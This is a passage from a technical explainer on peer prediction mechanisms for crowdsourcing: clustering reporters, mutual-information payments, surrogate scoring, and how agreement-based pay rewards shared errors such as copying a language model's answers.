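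The condition is harder to meet when many reporters have poor signals, because the pay for honest reporting is an average over all possible peers. If 70% of a reporter's peers can only guess, the pay of 0.18 in the running example falls to about 0.054. Putting the guessers in a separate cluster doesn't help, since the mechanism still draws peers from it. Schoenebeck and Yu describe the extreme case, in which only two people work and everyone else reports noise, so the pay for real work shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. They propose scoring each reporter against a combination of all the other reports, in which a learning algorithm can give the informative reports more weight.

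### What if reporters distort the learning?

CAHU learns its clusters and tables from the same people it pays, so reporters might lie to try to get a table that pays them more. Suppose reporters 3 and 4 agree to flip every answer. All four reporters now seem to lean the same way, so CAHU learns to pay for matches, and everyone still earns 0.233. A more elaborate plan can't do much better, because each pair's limit still applies when CAHU learns its table from false reports. The plotters can gain at most the two errors that CAHU would make if everyone were honest, however badly it clusters dishonest reports.

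As with CA, this protection depends on reporters not recognising the tasks, because answers based on a task's identity create correlation between reports that isn't in the signals.

### Sorting the reporters

To find the clusters, Agarwal and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which places one reporter at a time and never revises a placement:

1. Put the first reporter in a cluster.
2. For each new reporter, go through the existing clusters. Take one member of each as its representative, and find a third reporter who shares many tasks with both the representative and the newcomer.
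3. Estimate the third reporter's Delta matrix with the representative and with the newcomer, and measure the distance between the two.
4. If the distance is below a threshold for some cluster, add the newcomer to it. Otherwise, start a new cluster.

The mechanism uses a third reporter because the tables describe how a reporter's answers relate to other people's. Comparing the newcomer directly with the representative would not measure this. Two reporters who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 52% of yes/no tasks, barely better than chance. But each agrees on 56% of tasks with a reporter who is right 80% of the time, so the mechanism can treat them alike.

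If the estimates are exact, the algorithm sorts the example's four reporters correctly for any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8. Reporter 1 starts the first cluster. Measured against reporter 3, reporters 1 and 2 have d of −0.15 and −0.05, so the distance between them is 0.4 and reporter 2 joins the cluster. Measured against reporter 2, reporters 1 and 3 have d of +0.15 and −0.05, so the distance between them is 0.8 and reporter 3 starts a new cluster. Reporter 4 joins reporter 3 because its distance is 1.2 from reporter 1 (measured against reporter 2) but only 0.4 from reporter 3 (measured against reporter 1).

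Agarwal and colleagues prove that this recovers the right clusters with high probability if there is a clear gap, meaning that any two reporters look similar through every third reporter if they share a cluster and different through every third reporter if they don't. At most one grouping can satisfy this for a given threshold.

The second half of this condition is very demanding. A reporter who only guesses has a Delta matrix of zeros with everyone, so comparing any two people by their Delta matrices with the guesser shows no difference between them. One guesser is enough to break the condition if the other reporters are of two or more types. The algorithm might still work if it never uses the guesser for comparisons. But in one of the two task assignments that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the mechanism picks two reporters at random to make all the comparisons. If it picked a guesser,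 nearly everyone would end up in the same cluster.

### Estimating the tables without a model

After clustering, the simplest way to estimate a cluster matrix is to take one representative from each of the two clusters, have them answer the same tasks, and count how often each pair of reports occurs. This method requires no assumption about where the signals come from.

However, if a representative is not typical of its cluster, part of the learning error remains no matter how many tasks the two representatives answer. In the example, using reporters 1 and 3 as representatives would give the cross-cluster table a d of −0.15 instead of −0.10. The learning error would then be 0.2, far more than the 0.033 that the theorem leaves, although every sign would still be right.

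### Estimating them with the Dawid-Skene model

The second method uses the *Dawid-Skene model* of reporter errors, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 and which researchers often use to combine labels from many people. In this model, each task has a hidden true answer, and each reporter has a *confusion matrix*, which contains the probability of each signal for each true answer. For a reporter in the running example, the row for a true yes has 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, and the row for a true no has 0.2 for yes and 0.8 for no. For the extreme grader from the essay example, the rows for essays that deserve an A or a B put all the probability on A, and the rows for essays that deserve a C or a D put all of it on D.

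The model assumes conditional independence. The probability that reporters p and q see signals i and j on the same task is therefore

$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \pi_k\, C^p_{ki}\, C^q_{kj},$$

where π_k is the share of tasks with true answer k and C_ki is the probability of signal i when the truth is k. For two reporters in the running example, "yes, yes" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34, as before. Because the formula is linear in each reporter's confusion matrix, the mechanism can compute the cluster Delta matrices from the *average* confusion matrix of each cluster and doesn't need to know anyone's individual one.

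To estimate these averages, the mechanism takes three clusters at a time. For each task, it picks one report at random from each cluster, then counts how often each pair and triple of reports occurs across tasks. Many sets of confusion matrices could produce the same pair frequencies, but generally only one also fits the triple frequencies, apart from the labels of the true answers. A technique called tensor decomposition finds that set. To assign the labels, the algorithm assumes that each cluster, on average, gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

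Agarwal and colleagues think this last assumption usually holds, because it applies to a cluster's average and not to each individual. But their mechanism groups similar people, and two of the three types that motivate their work would form clusters that violate the assumption. A cluster of contrarians gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. The algorithm would label the contrarians' matrix as if they were accurate, so the resulting table would have the wrong signs when they are paired with accurate peers, and honest contrarians would lose money. Extreme graders never give the middle grades, even when those are correct. Several rows of their confusion matrix are also identical, which violates another assumption of the method. Estimating directly from pairs of reports avoids both problems.

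Conditional independence also limits which values of d can occur together. With two possible true answers, it makes d for any pair the product of the two reporters' accuracies and a constant. Multiplying d for reporters 1 and 2 by d for reporters 3 and 4 should therefore give the same result as multiplying d for 1 and 4 by d for 2 and 3. In the four-reporter example, the first product is 0.0225 and the second is 0.0025, so these reporters must share something besides the truth, which the Dawid-Skene model does not allow.

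### What it costs

Clustering greatly reduces the number of tables the mechanism has to learn. With 1,000 reporters and 5 clusters, it learns 15 tables, 10 for pairs of different clusters and 5 for clusters paired with themselves, compared with 499,500 for all pairs of reporters. The number of reports needed falls much less, because sorting the reporters into clusters also requires reports.

The following figures are for 1,000 reporters, 5 clusters and an accuracy of 0.1 at each step. They leave out constants and logarithms, so only their relative sizes mean much.

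| Step | Total reports grow with | Yes/no questions | Five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the reporters | reporters × signals² | 400,000 | 2.5 million |
| Learning the tables without a model | clusters × signals² | 2,000 | 12,500 |
| Learning the tables with Dawid-Skene | clusters × signals⁷ | 64,000 | 39 million |

All three also grow with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many reports. The second row assumes that the representatives answer the same tasks. If they draw tasks at random from a large pool, they must answer most of the pool to have enough tasks in common. The third row assumes that each cluster's members divide the tasks among themselves. If every reporter answers every task instead, the number of reports grows with the number of reporters rather than the number of clusters.

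Sorting takes 200 times as many answers as learning the tables without a model, and it doesn't reduce the work per person. With five grades, each of the 1,000 reporters still has to answer about 2,500 tasks, as many as it takes to learn the table for a single pair. But clustering allows sorting to be less accurate than the tables, because sorting only has to tell the types apart. If the types are far apart, a rough comparison is enough, and only a few representatives have to answer the many tasks that precise tables require.

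It is hard to see how clustering reporters by their signals could work in peer grading. Burrell and Schoenebeck put the number of assignments in a course at around ten, which gives only 30 to 60 reports per student. Agarwal and colleagues suggest collecting reports over a whole semester and computing the scores afterwards, but those 30 to 60 reports already cover a whole semester. They also suggest grouping people by observable characteristics, such as demographics or reputation scores. This would remove the need to learn the clusters from reports, if those characteristics predict how people grade.

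The Dawid-Skene method doesn't require any two people to answer thousands of the same tasks, because different members of a cluster can report on different tasks. With yes/no questions and 200 members per cluster, the figure in the table comes to 64 tasks per person. Agarwal and colleagues see a strong advantage for the method when there are few possible signals and it's hard to give people the same tasks.

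But the theorem behind the third row also contains a factor of 1/σ¹¹, which the table omits. Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of joint probabilities for two clusters. For two clusters of reporters like those in the running example, σ is 0.18 and the factor is about 150 million. The theorem shows that enough data will make the error as small as one likes, but it gives no realistic estimate of how much is needed. In practice, models may need far less. When Burrell and Schoenebeck added realistic statistical models of student grading to some of the mechanisms they tested, the payments reflected grading quality better and were more resistant to strategic reporting.

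### Tests on crowdsourcing data

Agarwal and colleagues used eight datasets from crowdsourcing platforms to test how much is lost by clustering workers. The number of clusters ranged from 5% to 15% of the number of workers.

| What workers did | Workers | Possible answers | Clusters at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate websites for appropriateness | 269 | 4 | 40 |
| Judge the sentiment of tweets | 83 | 2 | 12 |
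| Check websites for copyright infringement | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Identify dogs in photographs | 109 | 4 | 16 |
| Classify facial expressions | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge the relevance of search results | 766 | 4 | 115 |
| Decide whether an answer is spam | 150 | 2 | 23 |
| Decide whether a waterbird is a duck | 53 | 2 | 8 |

For each worker, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much less honest reporting paid under the cluster tables than under the worker's own pairwise tables. Without learning error, this shortfall is the most that the worker could gain by lying. When there were 15% as many clusters as workers, the average shortfall on every dataset was less than 20% of a worker's expected pay and less than 5% of the maximum pay. They regard the comparison with expected pay as the more realistic one.

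They grouped the workers with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of their own greedy method. The clustering worked slightly better when the distance between two confusion matrices gave more weight to more common true answers.

A possible gain of up to 20% of expected pay matters, but it is an upper limit that a worker could reach only by knowing a great deal about the others. The number of clusters is a bigger concern. The error stayed small when the number of clusters was a fixed percentage of the workers, so a population of 1,000 would need about 150 clusters and 11,325 tables. That is about 2% of the number of pairs, but far more than the 15 tables needed for five clusters.

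The test also favored the mechanism in several ways. The datasets contain the correct answers, and Agarwal and colleagues used them to estimate each worker's confusion matrix directly. They then calculated the Delta matrices from the Dawid-Skene formula, so workers' errors were independent by construction. They didn't measure the learning error, because workers had too few tasks in common to provide accurate Delta matrices for comparison. The greedy algorithm and direct estimation of the tables both need more overlap than this, which suggests that a platform would have to assign tasks differently to use them.

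### Clusters don't discount duplicates

CAHU uses clusters to interpret reports. It doesn't check whether two members of a cluster supply separate evidence, and it may pair a reporter with a peer from the same cluster. This favors reporters who always give the same answers.

Suppose 20 copies of one language model join 80 people. Each reporter is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and the people's errors are independent of one another and of the model's. Two copies always match on a shared task and match half the time on different tasks, so they earn 0.50 from each other. Every other pair earns 0.18. A person averages 0.18, while a copy averages (19 × 0.50 + 80 × 0.18) / 99, or about 0.24, even though the 20 copies together provide no more information than one.

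Putting the copies in their own cluster doesn't change these payments, because CAHU uses only the signs of the entries, and those for "yes, yes" and "no, no" are positive both within that cluster and between it and the people. Pairing reporters only across clusters would stop copies from earning money from each other, but CAHU draws peers from everyone.

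## How can mutual information between independent sources elicit expertise?

CAHU counts every correlation, whatever its cause, so it pays copies of a model for matching each other. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) assumes that two sources are conditionally independent given the true answer, so any correlation between them comes from that answer. Their mutual information is then information about the truth, and a buyer can measure it without learning the answer.

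Their example is forecasting whether a startup will succeed. One source is a description of the company, including its product and target customers, and the other is a survey of amateur investors. A machine-learning team can use the assumption to train two predictors, one for each source, on past startups without knowing which succeeded. A buyer can use it to pay two people for their forecasts immediately instead of waiting years for the outcome. Rewarding agreement alone would fail in both cases, because two predictors that always put the chance of success at 100% would agree perfectly.

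### From two forecasts to one ratio

Let a and b be what the two sources show about the same task. The ratio

$$K(a,b) = \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

is how many times more often a and b occur together than they would if the sources were unrelated. It uses the same probabilities as the Delta matrix, but divides them instead of subtracting. In the running example, K is 0.34/0.25 = 1.36 when both reporters see the same answer and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 when they see opposite ones. The average of log K over shared tasks is Shannon's mutual information.

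With yes/no signals, a mechanism can find K by counting pairs. That is hopeless if a signal is a whole company description that never occurs twice. Conditional independence provides another way to get K, in three steps:

1. Split the joint probability by the true answer y, so that P(a, b) is the sum over y of P(y) P(a, b | y).
2. Replace P(a, b | y) with P(a | y) P(b | y). Conditional independence allows this.
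3. Use Bayes' rule to replace P(a | y) with P(y | a) P(a) / P(y), and do the same for b.

Dividing by P(a)P(b) then gives

$$K(a,b) = \sum_y \frac{P(y \mid a)\,P(y \mid b)}{P(y)}.$$

The right-hand side contains only the prior (how common each answer is overall) and the two forecasts (the probability each source gives to each possible answer). If yes and no are equally common overall, two 80% forecasts for the same answer give 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 1.36. One 80% forecast for yes and one for no give 0.64, and both results match those from counting.

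Under the same assumption, the combined forecast for each answer is the product of the two forecasts divided by the prior, rescaled so that the results add up to one. With a 50% prior, two 80% forecasts for yes combine to about 94%, while an 80% forecast for yes and an 80% forecast for no combine to 50%.

### Paying two forecasters

In Kong and Schoenebeck's *common ground mechanism*, two people forecast the same question and each receives the logarithm of K, computed from their forecasts. In base 2, two honest reporters from the running example earn +0.44 bits when they agree and −0.64 bits when they disagree. They agree 68% of the time, so each earns about 0.096 bits on average, which is the mutual information between their signals. Mutual information is never negative, so honest reporters do not lose on average by taking part.

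To see why honesty is the best response, call the reporters Alice and Bob, and suppose that Bob is honest. If Alice reports the forecast q, her payment is

$$\log \sum_y \frac{q(y)\,P(y \mid b)}{P(y)} = \log \sum_y q(y)\,P(b \mid y) \;-\; \log P(b).$$

The sum on the right is the probability of Bob's signal implied by Alice's forecast. She therefore earns a logarithmic score for predicting what Bob saw, minus a term she cannot influence. That score is highest on average when the prediction matches her true belief about Bob's signal, and if the signals are conditionally independent, her honest forecast produces that belief.

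Suppose Alice's signal makes her 80% sure of yes. If she reports this honestly, her forecast implies a 68% chance that Bob saw yes, which is correct, and she scores 0.096 bits on average. If she claims to be certain, the implied chance is 80% and her average score falls to 0.038 bits. She would average 0.052 bits by reporting 60% and zero by reporting 50%.

But the single-question version has a bad equilibrium, in which both people claim to be certain of the same answer. K is then 1/0.5 = 2, and each person earns one bit, about ten times the honest payment. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that no single-question mechanism can rule out this kind of collusion.

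With several similar questions in random order, they can. The multi-question version rewards agreement on the same question and charges for agreement on different ones, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does for yes/no reports. For Shannon's information and natural logarithms, the payment is

$$1 + \ln K_{\text{same}} - K_{\text{different}},$$

averaged over the questions. For honest reporters, K averages 1 across different questions, so they expect 0.066, which is 0.096 bits in natural units. Two people who always claim to be certain of yes have K = 2 everywhere and lose 0.31.

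Other versions of mutual information give other payments of this form. One depends only on whether K is above or below 1. In the running example, it pays honest reporters 0.36, twice what CA pays. Like CA, it allows ties, since an 80% forecast and a 60% forecast can earn the same.

### Training two predictors without labels

If two predictors replace Alice and Bob, the payment becomes a training objective. Training adjusts the predictors and the prior to find the combination with the highest payment over a batch of unlabelled tasks. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *co-training*, after a 1998 paper by Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, most earlier methods avoided the constant predictors by requiring the candidates to be at least weakly accurate from the start, but their method does not require this.

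They prove that the maximum equals the mutual information between the two sources, and that the correct predictors reach it. A correct predictor assigns each answer its true probability given what the source shows. Under further conditions, the only other predictors that reach the maximum are the same ones with the answers relabelled. This ambiguity is unavoidable because unlabelled data cannot show which of the two groups of startups is the successful one.

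| | Training predictors | Paying for many forecasts | Paying for one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | correct predictors reach the maximum | no strategies pay more than honesty | honesty is an equilibrium |
| Conditional independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Similar tasks | yes | yes, in random order and at least two for one reporter | no |
| Prior for the answers | learned or known | known | known |
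| For honesty to be strictly best against an honest peer | does not apply | *stable* prior | *stable* prior |
| For only relabelling to tie | *well-defined* prior | *stable* and *well-defined* prior | not guaranteed |

The prior is *stable* if changing one reporter's forecast, while the other stays honest, always changes K for some signal. Stability would fail if Bob's signal were equally likely after a modest success and after a failure, since Alice could then move probability between those two outcomes without changing K. The results about ties also need a payment that changes whenever K does, which excludes the version that depends only on whether K is above 1. The training theorem also assumes that the search covers every possible predictor, and Kong and Schoenebeck do not analyse how much data or computation this takes.

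The prior is *well-defined* if only one set of forecasts, apart from relabelling, produces the observed values of K. This condition is much harder to meet, and the running example doesn't meet it. If the first source forecasts 100% instead of 80% and the second forecasts 68%, K is still 1 × 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36 for matching signals and 0.64 for opposed ones. These forecasts would be correct if the "truth" were whatever the first source shows. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that each source is always a possible truth in this sense, because the two sources are trivially independent once you know one of them.

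They expect the problem to disappear when the sources have many possible signals and the question has few answers, because there are then more equations than unknowns. For yes/no questions that isn't enough. If π is the prior probability of yes, and p and q are the two forecasts for yes, the identity simplifies to

$$K = 1 + \frac{(p-\pi)(q-\pi)}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

K stays the same if all of one source's forecasts move away from the prior by some factor and all of the other's move toward it by the same factor, however many signals there are. The only limit is that forecasts must stay between 0% and 100%. So the solution can be unique only if each source has at least one signal that makes the answer certain, which a startup's description or an investor survey will rarely do.

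In training, this means the procedure needs other information, such as a few labelled examples or a restricted set of candidates, both of which Kong and Schoenebeck suggest. The same problem affects the payments less, because honesty is still strictly best against an honest peer and no plan pays more. But two forecasters could agree that one will exaggerate and the other will hedge, and they would be paid just as much.

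### Learning the score for continuous signals

The identity needs a question with a fixed list of answers. If the buyer wants a measurement, such as how long a commute took, there may be no such list, and no two reports will be exactly the same. The pairing mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu can handle this case because it learns its scoring function from the reports. It relies on a *variational* formula, which expresses a quantity as the best value that any function in some family can reach. For Shannon's information in natural units, it is

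$$I(A;B) = \max_k \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}[k(a,b)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\big[e^{\,k(a,b)-1}\big] \Big\},$$

where k assigns a score to any pair of reports, and the averages run over pairs from the same task and from different tasks. The best choice is k = 1 + ln K, which gives the same payment as in the multi-question mechanism above. Any other function gives a lower value.

The mechanism sets aside some shared tasks and uses them to search a family of functions, such as neural networks, for the one that makes the difference in braces largest. It then uses that function to calculate payments for the remaining tasks.

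Misreporting changes a reporter's pay only in the way a different scoring function would, so nobody gains by misreporting to distort the scoring function being learned. If the scoring function learned from honest reports gives an expected payment within ε of the mutual information, no strategy can gain more than ε over honesty.

Suppose drivers report their commute times. The typical time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and each driver's own time varies around it with a standard deviation of 4, both following normal distributions. If two drivers both report nine minutes more than usual, the ideal score adds about 1.4 bits. If one reports nine minutes more and the other nine minutes less, it subtracts about 5 bits. Honest drivers average 0.74 bits. If the typical time varied by only 4 minutes and each driver's own time by 8, honest drivers would average 0.03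 bits.

This method needs similar tasks and *stochastic relevance*, meaning that any two different signals must lead a reporter to different beliefs about the peer's signal. It does not need conditional independence or even a true answer. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with reviewers who grade papers as reject, neutral or accept. Half of the papers are good. A reviewer grades a good paper as accept 60% of the time, neutral 20% and reject 20%, and for bad papers the chances of accept and reject are swapped. These signals are stochastically relevant, but their joint table has a determinant of zero, so Kong's determinant mechanism pays honest reviewers nothing on average. The same happens whenever reviewers with independent errors have more grades than there are kinds of paper.

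### Recovering accuracy scores

Like CA, these payments give a good forecaster less when the peer is weak. To measure each forecaster's accuracy, a buyer needs a score that corrects for the peer's quality. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) starts from an ordinary accuracy score S(q, y), which compares a forecast q with the true outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no). It replaces y with a reference answer z, which the mechanism draws at random according to a peer's forecast. If the peer forecasts 80%, z is yes 80% of the time.

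Let e₁ be the probability that the reference is wrong when the truth is yes, and e₀ the probability that it is wrong when the truth is no. The score when the reference is yes is

$$R(q,1) = \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1) - e_1\,S(q,0)}{1 - e_1 - e_0},$$

and the score when it is no has the same form with the roles of yes and no reversed. For instance, take the Brier score in the form 1 − (q − y)², and suppose the reference is wrong 20% of the time either way. A forecast of 80% would earn 0.96 if the truth were yes and 0.36 if it were no. The corrected scores are 1.16 when the reference is yes and 0.16 when it is no. If the truth is yes, the average is 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96, which is what the forecaster would have earned with the truth available.

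The mechanism can infer peers' error rates from how often they agree. It takes reference answers from three peers on each task and counts how often a given answer is yes, how often a given pair are both yes, and how often all three are yes. If 70% of true answers are yes and the references are wrong 20% of the time, these frequencies are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.3608. Only two explanations fit all three frequencies: the correct one, and one in which 30% of true answers are yes and the references are wrong 80% of the time. To choose between them, the buyer has to know whether yes or no is more often the true answer. The method fails if the two are equally common.

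With enough tasks and reporters, honesty is the best strategy whatever the peers do, as long as each person uses one strategy throughout and the peers' reports contain some information about the truth. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. But the equations rely on conditional independence. If the three peers in the example always made the same mistakes, all three frequencies would be 0.62, and the mechanism would estimate their error rates as zero.

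Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 14 datasets of human forecasts with known outcomes. Four contained geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, three came from a 2018 forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, and seven came from MIT studies with questions about state capitals, art prices and trivia. For each forecaster, they compared the score computed without outcomes to the true accuracy score.

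| Method | Datasets with a correlation above 0.8 (Brier or logarithmic score) |
|---|---|
| Surrogate scoring rules | 9 of 14 |
| Proxy scoring rules, which score forecasts against an adjusted average of all forecasts | at most 6 |
| Kong's determinant mechanism | at most 2 |
| CA | 0 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 0 |

Liu and colleagues note that the comparison is not entirely fair because the designers of the other methods had different goals. CA, the determinant mechanism and Peer Truth Serum score categorical answers, so the test had to convert forecasters' probabilities into categorical answers. All the methods did about equally well on a third accuracy measure, which depends only on how a forecaster ranks the questions.

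The surrogate scores also understated the penalties of poor forecasters. With the Brier score as a penalty from 0 to 2, the regression line had a slope of about 0.79, so someone with a true penalty of 1.0 received about 0.79 on average. The difference was small for good forecasters. Shared mistakes would have this effect, because a reference answer that repeats a forecaster's mistake makes the mistake look correct, but other causes are possible.

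### An early attempt to allow correlated mistakes

Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem requires the two sources to be independent of each other, but does not require independence within a source. *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to learn from annotators who make the same mistakes. One source is the item itself, such as a medical scan, and the other is all the labels annotators gave it. A neural network predicts the diagnosis from the scan, an aggregator predicts it from the labels, and training adjusts both to maximise their mutual information.

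In their example, 60 doctors from three hospitals label scans as benign or malignant. Five work at hospital A, 50 at B and five at C. Each hospital has one senior doctor, and the junior doctors trained by the same senior make highly correlated mistakes. A majority vote mostly reproduces hospital B's opinion. Methods that treat all 60 labels as independent evidence have the same problem.

The aggregator gives each doctor's label a weight for each diagnosis, adds up the weights and turns the totals into probabilities. This is the right way to combine independent experts, because the logarithms of their separate evidence add up. Cao and colleagues prove that it also works with correlated juniors if some group of experts is independent given the truth and the other labels add nothing to what that group knows. The aggregator can then give the juniors no weight, and nobody has to identify the seniors.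 They reported the best results to date in most of their experiments, including some on real data.

*Max-MIG* still requires the scan and the labels to be independent given the diagnosis. This excludes a common kind of shared mistake, in which doctors' errors depend on something visible in the scan other than the diagnosis. If a harmless shadow makes most doctors say "malignant", the network can learn to recognise the shadow too, and the two predictors will agree because of it. *Max-MIG* also only combines already collected labels, and provides no payments or incentives.

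### Where the argument needs independence

Every step in the derivation of the identity except step 2 is ordinary probability. Suppose the two reporters in the running example are still each right 80% of the time, but on half of the tasks they consult the same website and see the same answer, right or wrong. On the other half, their errors are independent. When the truth is yes, both see yes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72, but step 2 would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The right-hand side of the identity stays the same because the honest forecasts haven't changed.

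| Signals | True ratio K | K computed from the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the same answer | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| They see opposite answers | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Honesty is then no longer the best response. If Alice is 80% sure of yes, there is now an 84% chance that Bob saw yes too. Her honest forecast implies only a 68% chance, while claiming to be certain implies 80%, which is closer. If Bob is honest, she scores 0.27 bits on average for telling the truth and 0.36 for claiming to be certain. The multi-question version has the same flaw, because exaggerating does not change her average penalty for agreement on different questions.

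Schoenebeck and Yu's learned score avoids this problem because it estimates the true ratios from the reports instead of using the identity. Honest reporting stays optimal, but the pair now earns 0.37 bits, nearly four times what independent reporters earn, even though the pair together knows less about the truth.

Kong and Schoenebeck give a different example of the problem, in which both forecasters judge startups by the CEO's sex even though it has nothing to do with success. They say it is impossible to avoid paying the forecasters for this. Suppose half of the CEOs are men, and both forecasters give companies run by men an 80% chance of success and all others 20%. The forecasters always agree, and each earns 0.44 bits on average for forecasts that contain no information about success. Predictors trained on two sources that both record the CEO's sex could learn to forecast the CEO's sex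 instead of success.

The assumption would hold again if the "answer" included the CEO's sex, but the buyer would then be paying for something they don't want. Kong and Schoenebeck more usefully suggest withholding the information from one of the forecasters. They also point to research on cheap signals, which are answers that people can get with little effort and that others can get too. The reporters don't all have to be independent of each other. One suitable peer for each is enough, if the buyer knows enough about the reporters to choose one.

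## Why does paying for agreement reward shared errors?

Buyers often can't find a peer whose errors are independent of the reporter's. Under correlated agreement (CA), shared errors give reporters no reason to misstate a signal they already have, but their pay no longer reflects their accuracy. An answer that everyone can get with little effort may then earn more than careful private work.

### Shared errors don't make lying pay

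In the last section's example, two reporters are each right 80% of the time and, on half of the tasks, see the same answer on the same website. They agree on all of those tasks and on 68% of the others, or 84% overall. If both are honest, each earns 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34 under CA, compared with 0.18 when their errors are independent. If one of them flips every answer, both earn −0.34. A reporter who always says yes earns 0, and one who flips a coin on half of the tasks earns 0.17. Honesty still earns the most, and its lead over these alternatives is nearly twice what it is when errors are independent.

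Neither the proof by Shnayder and colleagues that CA is informed truthful nor the data-processing inequality assumes conditional independence. Both hold whether two signals are related because they reflect the truth or because they come from the same website.

The website nearly doubled the pair's pay without making either of them more accurate. For yes/no questions, the diagonal entry d of the Delta matrix splits into two parts:

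$$d = \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)(h_p-f_p)(h_q-f_q)}_{\text{from the truth}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[P(\text{both yes}\mid y) - P(p\text{ yes}\mid y)\,P(q\text{ yes}\mid y)\big]}_{\text{from shared errors}}$$

The part from the truth is the earlier formula for reporters with independent errors. The part from shared errors measures how much more often the two both say yes, for a given true answer y, than independent reporters would. For this pair, d is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, and their pay is twice that. CA pays the same rate for both parts, and the buyer can't tell the two parts apart using only one pair's reports.

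### A model that everyone can ask

So far each reporter has had only one signal per task. Suppose they can also ask a language model that is right 70% of the time, answers yes as often as no, and gives everyone the same answer. Its errors are independent of the reporters' own errors. A reporter who submits the model's answer is a *copier*.

| Pair | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Score |
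|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest reporters | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| An honest reporter and a copier | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Two copiers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two people who were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would earn 0.08. The copiers earn 0.42 more because they share their errors.

The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent payments for agreement from rewarding shared errors, because the reporter didn't compute the model's answer from their own careful signal. The inequality limits what a reporter with both signals can earn from any report based on them, but it doesn't imply that the careful signal earns more than the model's answer.

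In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider workers who do some tasks properly and copy or guess on the rest. They show that the best-paid outcome for a pair of such workers is always that both work, both copy, or one works and the other copies. Their proof is for a variant of CA that accounts for the model's answers, which a later section covers, but the same reasoning applies to plain CA. More elaborate strategies, such as doing the work and then blending the result with the model's answer, can sometimes pay more. Zhang and colleagues consider these unrealistic, since someone who has already done the work has little reason to cheat.

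Copying doesn't pay if everyone else is honest, since a lone copier earns 0.12 instead of 0.18. Let c be the share of a reporter's possible peers who copy. Honest work and copying pay the same when

$$0.18(1-c) + 0.12c = 0.12(1-c) + 0.50c,$$

which gives c = 0.06/0.44, or about 13.6%. In a crowd of 100, once 14 of the other 99 reporters copy, an honest reporter would earn more by copying too. Each person who switches makes copying more attractive to the rest. When half of the peers copy, an honest reporter earns 0.15 and a copier 0.31, although the honest one is right more often.

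The copying can also be spread across everyone. If each person copies the model on one task in seven, the share of copied reports is 14.3%, and each would earn more by copying on every task.

If everyone copies the model, pay per task rises from 0.18 to 0.50, but the majority answer of five reporters is right only 70% of the time, compared with about 94% when they report honestly. The buyer could get the same answers by asking the model once, without paying any reporters.

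### How the threshold moves

Let p be the accuracy of honest work and q the accuracy of the model. Define a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Two honest reporters then earn a²/2, a mixed pair ab/2, and two copiers 1/2. If the effort of honest work costs e per task, in the same units as the score, the two strategies pay the same when

$$c^* = \frac{a(a-b) - 2e}{1 + a^2 - 2ab}.$$

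With a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and no effort cost, this gives a threshold of 0.12/0.88, or 13.6% again. The table shows the threshold for other accuracies, also with no effort cost.

| Model's accuracy | Honest work right 70% of the time | Right 80% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.8% | 26.5% | 39.0% |
| 60% | 8.0% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 0 | 13.6% | 32.0% |
| 75% | 0 | 7.9% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 23.5% |

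Copying the model earns more than reporting honestly once the share of peers who copy it passes a threshold. The threshold falls as the model improves, and reaches zero when the model is as accurate as the person. From then on, copying earns more even if every peer is honest. The threshold never rises above 50%, even for people who make no mistakes, so copying earns more whenever most peers copy.

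The cost of effort lowers the threshold further. If honest work costs 0.03 per task, copying becomes worthwhile once 6.8% of peers copy, and if it costs 0.06 or more, copying is worthwhile even if no peers copy. The buyer can make effort matter less by multiplying all the payments, but this gets expensive. Honest pay only has to exceed the cost of effort to beat a reporter who always says yes, but it has to be three times that cost to beat a lone copier of the 70% model, and six times with a 75% model. Even unlimited pay only raises the threshold back to 13.6%.

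Copiers can earn at most 0.50, and copiers of real models may earn less. If two runs of the model give the same answer only 90% of the time, copiers earn 0.40 from each other and the threshold rises to 17.6%. Copiers also earn less if the model often gives the same answer to different tasks. If it says yes to 90% of tasks, two copiers' answers match on 82% of pairs of different tasks, so they earn 0.18. The next section covers how closely the errors of real models agree.

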